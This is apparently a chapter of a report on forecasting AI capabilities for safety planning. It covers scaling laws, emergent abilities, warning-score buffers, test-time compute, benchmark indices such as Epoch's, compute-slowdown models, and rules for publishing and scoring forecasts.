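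Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores were too noisy, showed no trend, got worse as the models improved, changed direction or rose suddenly. The 39% is partly due to a strict definition of predictable, which excludes S-shaped rises. The researchers used models from existing studies, and say that better methods may make scores easier to forecast.

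More worryingly, they found that scores on a test of common sense rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean curve in another. The studies used different models and question formats, including different numbers of answer choices. A developer therefore cannot assume that a curve published for a benchmark will hold for its own models, or even for the same models under a different version of the test.

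### Sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected dozens of examples. Models in the GPT-3 family got almost no three-digit addition and subtraction problems right until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, when scores rose sharply. In another task, models had to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations, did no better than chance, but Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴, did. A forecaster who extrapolated from the smaller models' flat scores would have missed both abilities.

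Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. The expected number of wrong digits falls steadily over the same range, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

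When the researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic in roughly this way, the jumps disappeared. When they also tested the models on more problems, even the small models did slightly better than chance. On BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved while scores were still flat, but they could not use this to predict the model size at which scores would start to rise.

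Later experiments found jumps that better scoring does not remove. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same data. On four of 12 tests, including exam questions and mathematics problems, every model performed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to rise. On the exam questions, the probability that the models assigned to the correct answer also stayed flat until the loss reached that level.

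Luck can also determine the model size at which a score jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. At some sizes, the models split into a group that could handle longer numbers than those in training and a group that mostly could not. The chance of success rose gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump. The two groups remained distinct when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. They found a similar split when they retrained parts of small language models, but training many large models from scratch was too expensive.

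The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. This dispute matters less for safety than it may seem, because a criminal who needs all five steps of a task to work gains nothing if only the first four do. The danger can therefore jump even if the model improves steadily at each step. A developer should keep measuring danger by complete success, but also record how many steps the model completes, which may give an earlier warning.

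### Ceilings on attainable scores

Models with the same training compute can get very different scores, because developers use different data and post-training (the training that follows pre-training). In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore forecast the highest score that models usually reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. They used thousands of results from open-weight models on six benchmarks to fit S-shaped curves meant to lie above the scores of 98% of models. They then checked whether the curves held for models released in the next few months.

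On four of the benchmarks, which tested scientific knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share of later models below the ceiling stayed within two percentage points of the target. Too many later models scored above the ceiling in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on a test of following instructions. Zhang and colleagues also tested about 2,400 other models released up to March 2026, and again the main exceptions were in mathematics.

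The check was easier than forecasting a larger model's scores, because the researchers compared old and new models only within the range of compute they had already seen. Taking compute into account also helped less than one might expect. The share of later models below the S-shaped ceiling differed from its target by an average of 2.2 percentage points across the six benchmarks, compared with 3.6 for a flat ceiling that ignored compute.

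Zhang and colleagues estimated that the ceiling for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on difficult mathematics problems between the earliest and latest models in their data. Some of this rise probably came from training models of the same size on more text, so not all of it was progress at fixed compute. But a developer that had concluded from an early ceiling that a small model could not solve such problems would have been badly wrong.

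### How large a safety buffer should be

A developer can use the slope of its score curve to set its warning score. Suppose the danger line is 50%, log-odds rise by 0.5 per doubling of effective compute, and the developer tests at every sixfold rise in effective compute, as some early frameworks promised. (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, from 2023, counted both extra compute and better algorithms as scaling.) A sixfold rise is about 2.58 doublings, so log-odds rise by about 1.29 between tests.

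A score of 30% has log-odds of −0.85. Adding 1.29 gives 0.44, which corresponds to a score of about 61%. A model 20 points below the danger line of 50% at one test would therefore be about 11 points above it at the next. To set the warning score, the developer subtracts 1.29 from the log-odds of 50%, which are 0. The result, −1.29, corresponds to a score of about 22%. Any model that scores higher than that could cross the danger line before the next test.

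If the warning came only when a model was within a fourfold increase in compute of the danger line, as in the earlier Google DeepMind example, the warning score would be 27%. A model scoring just below that would reach about 57% by the next test.

A steeper slope requires a much lower warning score, as the next table shows for a danger line of 50%.

| Rise in log-odds per doubling | A score of 30% after a sixfold rise | Warning score with tests at every sixfold rise | Warning score with tests at every doubling |
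|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 45% | 34% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 22% | 38% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 13% | 32% |
| 1 | 85% | 7% | 27% |

With a slope of 1, a developer that tests at every sixfold increase in training compute has to set the warning score as low as 7%. Testing at every doubling allows a warning score of 27% for the same slope, so most developers would be better off testing more often. More frequent tests also limit the harm if the developer has underestimated the slope.

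These figures assume a perfect forecast. Owen found an average error of 18 percentage points when forecasting individual tasks over a tenfold increase in compute. If the developer wants to allow for an error of that size, it should act whenever the predicted score at the next test is above 32%. With a slope of 0.5 and sixfold intervals, that lowers the warning score from 22% to about 11%.

Measurement error further lowers the score a model can have and still be cleared. On the 40-task security test described earlier, a developer that compares the upper 95% limit of a model's score with a warning score of 22% could clear only a model that solved three tasks or fewer. The margin is even narrower on a multiple-choice test with four options, where guessing gives 25%. For a danger line of 50%, the warning score is 34% with a slope of 0.5 and 28% with a slope of 1. A test would need well over a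 thousand questions to distinguish 28% reliably from guessing.

### Undisclosed compute

Companies have published training compute for few of the leading models since GPT-4, so outsiders often have to guess it or use release dates instead.

If an outsider overestimates every model's compute by the same factor, the forecast does not change, because the curve depends only on compute ratios. Errors that differ between models do shift the forecast. With a slope of 0.5, underestimating only the next model's compute by half lowers its forecast score from 62% to 50%.

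Combining models from several companies adds another problem, because two companies' models could have the same compute, or even the same loss on some body of text, and still differ in how well they write code. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss did equally well on their tests, whatever their size, but those models all had the same training data and basic design. A regulator that wants to check a developer's forecast therefore needs the compute and scores of that developer's smaller models.

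### Reinforcement learning

The basic method works best when pre-training accounts for most of a model's ability. That was roughly true of GPT-4 on exams. On multiple-choice exam questions, OpenAI found that the model did equally well on average before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer.

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to reward models for solving problems, particularly those whose answers a computer can check. This can raise scores without changing pre-training compute. Zhang and colleagues found that post-training of all kinds improved scores only a little on knowledge-heavy questions but a lot in mathematics and in following instructions. Post-training may also greatly improve dangerous abilities in computer security, as it does in mathematics, because a program can often check whether an attack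 worked.

It is better to give every small model the same post-training as the planned large one, and fit the curve to the results, than to add reinforcement learning compute to C. Adding it to C assumes that an operation contributes equally in both kinds of training. The fitted curve may still miss some of the gain from post-training. In Zhang and colleagues' newer models, the ceiling in mathematics rose mainly at high levels of compute, with little sign of improvement at lower levels. If a new method helps only large models, tests on small ones will not show the gain. After any major change in post-training, a developer should test sooner than usual and fit the curve again.

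### Compute at test time

The computing power a model uses while working on a task is called test-time compute. A model can use more of it by making one long attempt, in which it checks its work and corrects mistakes, or by making several separate attempts. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied the effect of test-time compute by giving models different limits on the number of tokens they could use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that a model's capability is a curve over test-time compute, and that a single score taken while the curve is still rising is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

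About 8% of the tasks in AISI's set of narrow cybersecurity challenges took models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took as many as 50 million. In an exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. But on a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks more compute helps most where a model can check its own work, as in programming and computer security.

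Low token budgets affect forecasts as well as scores, because newer models make better use of additional tokens. AISI estimated models' time horizons on cybersecurity tasks at an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

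AISI measured that trend against release dates, not training compute. But if the slope in the buffer calculation also rose by 60%, from 0.5 to 0.8, the warning score for a danger line of 50% would fall from 22% to 11%. A developer that fits its curve at a small budget could therefore set the warning score far too high, even if its forecasts for that budget are accurate.

A forecast should specify the token budget as well as the test. Like the rest of elicitation, the budget should match what a determined attacker could afford, and that amount will grow as tokens become cheaper. Running every small model at that budget may be expensive, so a developer could run most of them at a low budget and a few at a high one, and publish a forecast for each budget. AISI is developing ways to predict high-budget performance from cheaper runs.

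## Forecasting scores from the calendar date

Outsiders nearly always know a leading model's release date, even when they have to guess its training compute. Many published forecasts therefore extend a curve fitted to the best score so far at each release date.

Forecasting scores from the date can work because training compute and algorithmic efficiency have mostly grown together in each year's best models, so the date stands in for both. The forecaster does not have to estimate algorithmic efficiency, the least certain part of effective compute. But the date is informative only about leading models, since a small, cheap model released today may be weaker than the best one of two years ago.

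A forecast based on the date also doesn't account for why scores rose, so it stays the same even if companies slow their spending on compute or discover a better way to train models. It doesn't help a developer much with its own next model, especially if that model will use far more compute than usual. And because models exist before their release dates, a company may have to deal with a possibly dangerous ability before any curve of public scores reaches it, as with OpenAI's Astra.

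### Six routes to a score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to forecast the best score on a benchmark. Two went directly from an input x, which was either the release date or the logarithm of training compute, to the score S:

S = σ(ax + b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

This is the S-shaped curve described earlier. The other four routes first predicted a measure of general ability, z, and then converted it into a score:

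z = cx + d

S = σ(gz + h)

The researchers estimated the constants from data. One measure of general ability was a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The ratings work like those in chess. The other was the first principal component of several benchmark scores, the weighted combination that captures the most variation between models. Earlier research had found that this component accounted for about 80% of the variation.

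Combining the second pair of equations gives S = σ(gcx + gd + h), which has the same form as the direct route, so any advantage of the two-step route must come from the data. The researchers fitted the first step only to the few frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model (or no model with less compute) had beaten. They could fit the second step to all the models because they expected the relationship between general ability and score to be the same for weak and strong models.

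They then ran a backtest, which means fitting a method to older data and comparing its predictions with newer data. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for frontier models on six benchmarks, in percentage points. (It is a root-mean-square error, so large misses count more.)

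| Intermediate measure | Error starting from compute | Error starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

For frontier models, the best date-based method had an error of 8.2 points, compared with 10.5 for the best compute-based one. This is weak evidence that dates are better, because there were few frontier models to predict. Some of the test periods also lasted only two months, so the backtest is a poor guide to the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead. When the researchers predicted scores for all models, compute did better than the date, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6.

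### The forecasts for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for three benchmarks that test models as agents, meaning systems that use tools and work through many steps. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. A RE-Bench score of 0 matches the performance of the starting code, and a score of 1 matches that of human experts.

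The researchers predicted a model's Chatbot Arena rating from the date, then its score from that rating. This method came second in the backtest, but they used it because nearly all leading models had a rating, while many lacked some of the benchmark scores needed to calculate the principal component.

They made separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation. For weak elicitation, they gave 17 models the same simple tools and limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For strong elicitation, they added results from public leaderboards, where other teams had tuned their tools and prompts to the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple tools and 62% with the best public setup. For RE-Bench, they had only METR's scores for eight models, obtained without much elicitation, so they made no forecast for strong elicitation.

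Epoch AI later collected the best results from the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Forecast with weak elicitation | Forecast with strong elicitation | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The best published results usually come from strong elicitation, so for the first two benchmarks it is fair to compare them with the higher forecast. That forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench.

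These misses can also be measured in time, because the paper estimates when models would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench and the expert level on RE-Bench. Judging by the curves those dates imply, models reached their SWE-bench Verified score about three months later than forecast, their Cybench score about six months earlier, and their RE-Bench score nearly a year and a half earlier. A company that had planned its safeguards around the Cybench forecast would have had about six months less to prepare than it expected.

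The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified may have come from mixing different setups. If newer models also tended to have better tools, some of the curve's rise would have come from the tools rather than the models, and the forecast would have extended both kinds of progress. The researchers also assumed that scores could reach 100%. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5–10% of the problems are faulty, and found that the models it had run had together solved only 87%. With a ceiling of 93%, the same curve would have given a forecast of about 81%, almost exactly right. But it is easy to find a ceiling that fits once the result is known, and Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems were keeping scores near 80%.

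By early 2025, few people had tried hard to improve models' Cybench scores, so the "strong elicitation" data were not much stronger than the rest. The forecast in effect assumed that this lack of effort would continue. Even with the method's backtest error of 9.5 points added, the forecast would have been below the actual score.

The RE-Bench forecast of 0.73 assumed weak elicitation throughout, so the best published score, 1.13 from Gemini 3 Pro, does not by itself show that the method failed. That score also covered only five of the seven tasks. A fair test would require running a model from late 2025 under METR's original conditions. The researchers had warned that the forecast might be too low, and their 95% interval for reaching the expert level ran from August 2025 to May 2033. The result fell within that interval, but a range of nearly eight years is little help in deciding when to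 build safeguards.

Changes in training probably contributed to both underestimates. Nearly all the models behind the forecasts had improved mainly through more pre-training. By 2025, companies were using much more reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a summary of the same work, says that some of the authors thought the estimates too conservative for this reason. The change in training cannot be the whole explanation, because reasoning models should also have done well on software problems, where the forecast was too high. Chatbot Arena ratings may also have contributed, because they measure which answers people prefer, and a model can get much better at using tools without people liking its conversational answers much more.

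### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks often saturate within a year or two, which leaves a forecaster with a short trend for each. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI uses a version of their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The expected score is

S = σ(r(M − D))

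where M is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and r is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Two models can be compared without having taken the same test, as long as other models connect them. Suppose r is 0.1 for both an old test and a new one. Model A scores 50% on the old test, model B scores 90% on the old test and 20% on the new one, and model C scores 60% on the new test. B's ability is then 22 points above the old test's difficulty and 14 points below the new one's, so the new test is 36 points harder. A's ability equals the old test's difficulty, and C's is 4 points above the new test's, so C is 40 points above A.

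A computer estimates all the values together. The version described in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* uses 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation doesn't use dates or compute, so it doesn't force the index to rise steadily over time.

Forecasting a particular benchmark requires converting the index back into a score, and the result depends heavily on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

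### A change of pace in 2024

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best index score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A forecast that assumed the old rate would have been about 5 points too low after nine months. An error of that size could mean predicting 48% on ARC-AGI when the actual score is 72%, or 49% on WeirdML when the actual score is 59%.

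Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones. It used four measures of progress: the index, METR's time horizons, a set of mathematics benchmarks and WeirdML. On the first three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted later results best. On the index, the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

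Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so it is unclear from the data whether progress jumped to a new steady rate or is still speeding up. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on such conditions. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well. A forecaster should therefore be cautious about applying the faster rate to areas such as advice on laboratory work.

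Steady progress can also easily look like an acceleration. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. In the real data, they found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling they had chosen as their threshold.

The faster trend has held up reasonably well so far. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated progress at 0.55 units a year on their original scale, or about 13 points on the current one. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, that rate predicts about 161 for June 2026. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, released that month, a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159 to 166. But Ho and colleagues found that the same kind of forecast made in September 2024, just as reasoning models arrived, would have been too low. Straight-line forecasts seem to work well until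 companies change how they train models, which is when developers most need a warning.

### What is a point worth?

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this equality depends on the S-shaped curve the researchers chose. They could stretch the upper part of the scale, change the shape of the curves to match, and predict exactly the same benchmark scores. Progress that had looked steady would then appear to accelerate. Benchmark results can rank models, but they do not provide a natural unit of ability like the metre or the second.

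When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the index rises in a straight line, while the time horizon grows about sevenfold every year. The same progress can therefore look gradual on a graph of the index and explosive on a graph of the time horizon.

Some of the apparent acceleration may also have come from a change in what researchers measured. Many of the benchmarks introduced around 2024 tested mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. The similar change in time horizons only partly confirms the acceleration, because METR's tasks also favour these skills.

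A forecaster can avoid some of this difficulty by using the index only as an intermediate step in predicting test scores. "The best model will score 75% on this test by June" has a definite meaning regardless of how general ability is measured. The choice of scale can still affect the forecast, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. But other people can check the predicted score against the actual one, which they can't do with a claim that models will become twice as capable.

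A single number also leaves out each model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than expected from its overall ability, while several Claude models did worse than expected on a benchmark involving images. A developer worried about hacking should check whether its own models follow the general trend on hacking tests before relying on the index.

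Anyone who forecasts the index has to say which version they mean, because Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds data. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, while a different version lists it at 153.1. That 0.9-point difference amounts to nearly a month of progress at the recent rate.

### If compute growth slows

A trend in scores over time continues only as long as whatever drives it continues. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that compute drives time horizons, and that if compute grows half as fast, time horizons will also grow half as fast.

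Their argument starts from effective compute. A model's time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Writing g for the growth rate of each quantity,

g(Y) = γ × (g(C) + g(A))

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon for each 1% rise in effective compute.

The next step is to explain g(A). Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and that the compute available for experiments, X, limits how fast they can do so. They borrow an equation from the economics of innovation:

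g(A) is proportional to Xᵐ / Aᵖ

More experimental compute speeds up progress, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If A grows at a steady rate, Aᵖ must grow at the same rate as Xᵐ, so g(A) = (m/p) × g(X), meaning that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute.

If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate, g(compute), the two equations combine into

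g(Y) = γ × (1 + m/p) × g(compute)

Both time horizons and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so the researchers infer that γ was constant too. If it stays constant, time horizons will grow in proportion to compute.

During those years, time horizons doubled about every seven months. A forecaster who extends that trend for two years expects an elevenfold increase. If compute growth halves at the start of the two years, the doubling time becomes 14 months and the increase is only a little over threefold.

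Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon would be delayed by seven years. The most distant milestones are delayed most because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. The scenario is meant mainly as an illustration, and nobody can check it yet because the slowdown hasn't happened.

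The researchers tested one part of the theory. If γ is constant, then among models with the same algorithms, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They checked this in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, mostly using time horizons estimated from other benchmarks. A common slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, or 95% after they adjusted for inefficient training. The slope implied that ten times as much training compute nearly triples the time horizon.

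That supports the link between training compute and time horizons, but not the claim that algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows. Both quantities grew steadily over the same six years, and the data would look the same if algorithms had been improving for some other reason. The gains from compute also showed signs of levelling off in the largest models. Allowing for this increased the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon from two years to seven.

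The assumption of steady growth is also doubtful. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis found that time horizons started growing faster in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. If compute growth did not speed up to match, something other than the amount of compute was responsible, and the growth rates of time horizons and compute are not strictly proportional.

The basic model also omits human researchers, but adding them changes little. Whitfill and colleagues roughly estimate that halving compute growth would then cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could matter much more. If they can find better algorithms without many more experiments, progress could speed up even while compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues assume this won't happen, and say that their model holds only until such a feedback loop begins.

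A forecast based on the date could be wrong in either direction. If compute growth slows and nothing replaces it, models will reach dangerous scores later than forecast, and a developer that relied on the forecast will have built its safeguards early. If AI speeds up research, models will reach those scores sooner, perhaps before the safeguards are ready. A developer that forecasts by date should state how fast it expects compute to grow and how much research it expects AI to do, and revise the forecast when either assumption fails, even if scores are still following the trend.

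## How to publish a forecast so that it can be scored

If a company predicts that "models will score about 75% on this hacking test next year", readers can argue afterwards about which models, which edition of the test and whose measurements it meant. The forecast below, for an invented company and test, is much less ambiguous.

| Item | Published text |
|---|---|
| Test | Version 1.2 of a 200-task hacking test. An outside firm keeps an archived copy. |
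| Model | Our next large model, whether or not we release it. |
| Elicitation | One attempt per task, with up to 10 million tokens and the tools listed in an annex. |
| Tester | The same outside firm, using its own software. |
| Dates | Testing ends on June 30, 2027. Corrections count until August 31. |
| Compute | Between 4 × 10²⁶ and 6 × 10²⁶ operations in training. |
| Prediction | A 10% chance of a score below 55%, an even chance of one below 78%, and a 10% chance of one above 95%. |
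| Changes | If the test's owner revises or withdraws it, the firm uses its archived copy. If the firm cannot run the test, or our compute falls outside the range, the forecast is void and we say so publicly. |

### When the test changes

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, the hardest of which make up Tier 4. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the final count was 42%, and the version released in June corrected 135 of those problems and removed the other 12.

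Epoch AI puts the error rate of the old version at 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4. A model that solved every sound problem in Tier 4 would therefore score about 60% on the old version but could score 100% on the new one.

Manifold, a website where people bet play money on forecasts, has had questions with opposite rules for what happens when a benchmark is updated. *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* switches to the updated version if its difficulty is comparable. Another question, on whether an AI would reach 80% on Tiers 1–3, counts only the original benchmark. Read strictly, that rule makes "yes" almost impossible, because a model could get past about 57% only by matching Epoch AI's wrong answers. The first rule is better, but someone still has to decide whether a test with corrected answers is comparably difficult. Metaculus, another forecasting site, annulled the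 Tier 4 part of *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, a question with 143 forecasters, but settled the parts on three other benchmarks.

A forecast of time horizons should also specify the tasks and the code that will turn the results into a time horizon, because both affect the outcome. In March 2026, METR fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered its 50% time horizons for recent models by up to 20%. If time horizons double every four months, a 20% drop is equivalent to more than a month of progress. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on the full set of tasks, but only about 7 hours when METR left out the tasks it had made public.

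Sometimes a company abandons a test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark in February. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions. Every leading model OpenAI tested could also reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which it must have seen in training.

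The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had cited. A model that had not memorised the answers would probably not have scored much above 84%. Forecasts of 87% or 88% for the end of 2025 may therefore have been too high partly because of the flawed problems.

One Manifold question about a different benchmark becomes void if anyone substantially modifies or discontinues the test. People often abandon tests because models have become good at them, so voiding the forecasts would remove many of the cases in which progress was fast. Scoring forecasts on an archived copy of the test avoids this, provided that the problems have not leaked into training data. If a company does have to void a forecast, it should keep the forecast in its published record so that readers can see how many it has voided.

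Forecasts about a company's own risk ratings have the same weakness. In a survey that closed in January 2025, people estimated the chance that OpenAI would rate a model "High" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks by the end of the year. In April, OpenAI replaced the framework it used for these ratings. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), who organised the survey, said in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they would treat this question as ambiguous, along with one about persuasion, a category OpenAI had dropped. But the final results, published by Epoch AI, list the first question as a "yes". The organisers could have avoided this reversal by stating at the start how they would treat a rating under a new framework.

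### Which results count

OSWorld tests whether a model can carry out simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Its developers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and have changed about 10% since, and another 10% or so depend on live websites. Epoch AI therefore warns against comparing scores over time.

In its report on the 2025 survey, Epoch AI first gave the best OSWorld score as 66.3%, then changed it to 72.6% after publication. In Manifold's market *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025*, the first score falls in the 60–70% range and the second in the 70–80% range, which won. The traders had also disagreed about whether scores on the July revision of OSWorld counted. One pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26–28% on the original and about 36% on the revision, while an OpenAI agent scored 36% on the original and about 31% on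 the revision. The post *Checking in on AI-2027*, which graded a scenario of rapid AI progress, had both problems. It used the revision although the scenario referred to the original, and its author later found a higher score.

A deadline for corrections settles such disputes, though it may settle some of them wrongly. Two months after testing ends seems a reasonable compromise.

Elicitation rules can also determine which score counts. Binksmith and colleagues refused to count o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because it came from the best of five attempts, but on RE-Bench they accepted a score from the best of 128 attempts. Both decisions followed from the same rules. An AI system could not have an unfair advantage over the people it was compared with, or cost more than paying people to do the work. These rules are sensible but hard to apply, since companies often don't publish what a test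 run cost. The organisers had to guess whether o3's score on FrontierMath qualified. Limits on attempts and tokens are easier to check.

The choice of tester also affected scores on FrontierMath. The survey gave participants a starting score of 24%, from OpenAI's test of o3, but the organisers settled the question using Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%. Anyone who extended a trend from 24% started about five points too high. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI also had access to all but 50 of the first 300 questions and their solutions, which is another reason to prefer an independent tester. Independent testers change their methods as well. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and significantly upgraded its testing software in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

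A forecast of the best score by any model also depends on which models people test. Gemini 3 Pro's score settled the RE-Bench question, but Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if someone had tested them. A company can avoid this problem by forecasting the score of its own next model and committing to have that model tested.

Some disputes will remain, so every forecast needs a named judge. In the 2025 survey, Eli Lifland resolved the questions and chose the scoring method while also entering forecasts. Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. A better arrangement would be a judge who has made no forecast and a scoring method fixed before anyone enters.

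### The missing compute figures

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined whether public records contain enough data to forecast capabilities from compute. It covered 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026. Estimates of training compute were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems (those whose weights are not public), including every one released in 2026. All 35 open systems had compute estimates, but none had a METR time horizon. Only seven of the 62 systems had both.

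Costa chose the systems by hand and acknowledges that the percentages describe this sample, not all AI models. But the aim was to relate compute to capability, so the selection should have favoured systems with both figures, which makes it more striking that so few had them. The finding also fits with what Whitfill and colleagues encountered when they had to estimate most of their open models' time horizons from other benchmarks.

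Some of the audit's other results are weaker. Costa reports that 52 of 71 quantitative observations (73%) came from METR, so errors in METR's methods could affect most of the record. But 52 is exactly twice the number of systems with METR results, which suggests that the audit counted each system's 50% and 80% time horizons separately. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to about 58%.

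Costa also compared the two versions of METR's task set, using seven models tested on both. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, so a forecast of fourfold growth on the old scale would be more than fivefold on the new one. But the 95% interval for that factor ran from 2.0 to 2.6, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference between the scales would take about 31 models. Developers of a new version should therefore run many old models on it, including weak ones.

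### How to score the forecast

Suppose a company gives a probability p that its next model will cross a danger line. The Brier score is

(p − x)²

where x is 1 if the model crosses the line and 0 if it does not. The log score is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the company gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both.

Forecasters get the best expected score under either rule by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance but reports p, the expected Brier score is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p². This is lowest, at 0.21, when p is 0.7. Reporting 100% to sound confident raises the expected score to 0.30.

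Brier and log scores differ most when something unlikely happens. If one company gives a 1% chance of crossing the line, another gives 0.1%, and both models cross it, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A company that had said 0% would get an infinitely bad log score. The log score is therefore better for rare dangers, where it matters whether a company thought the chance was one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

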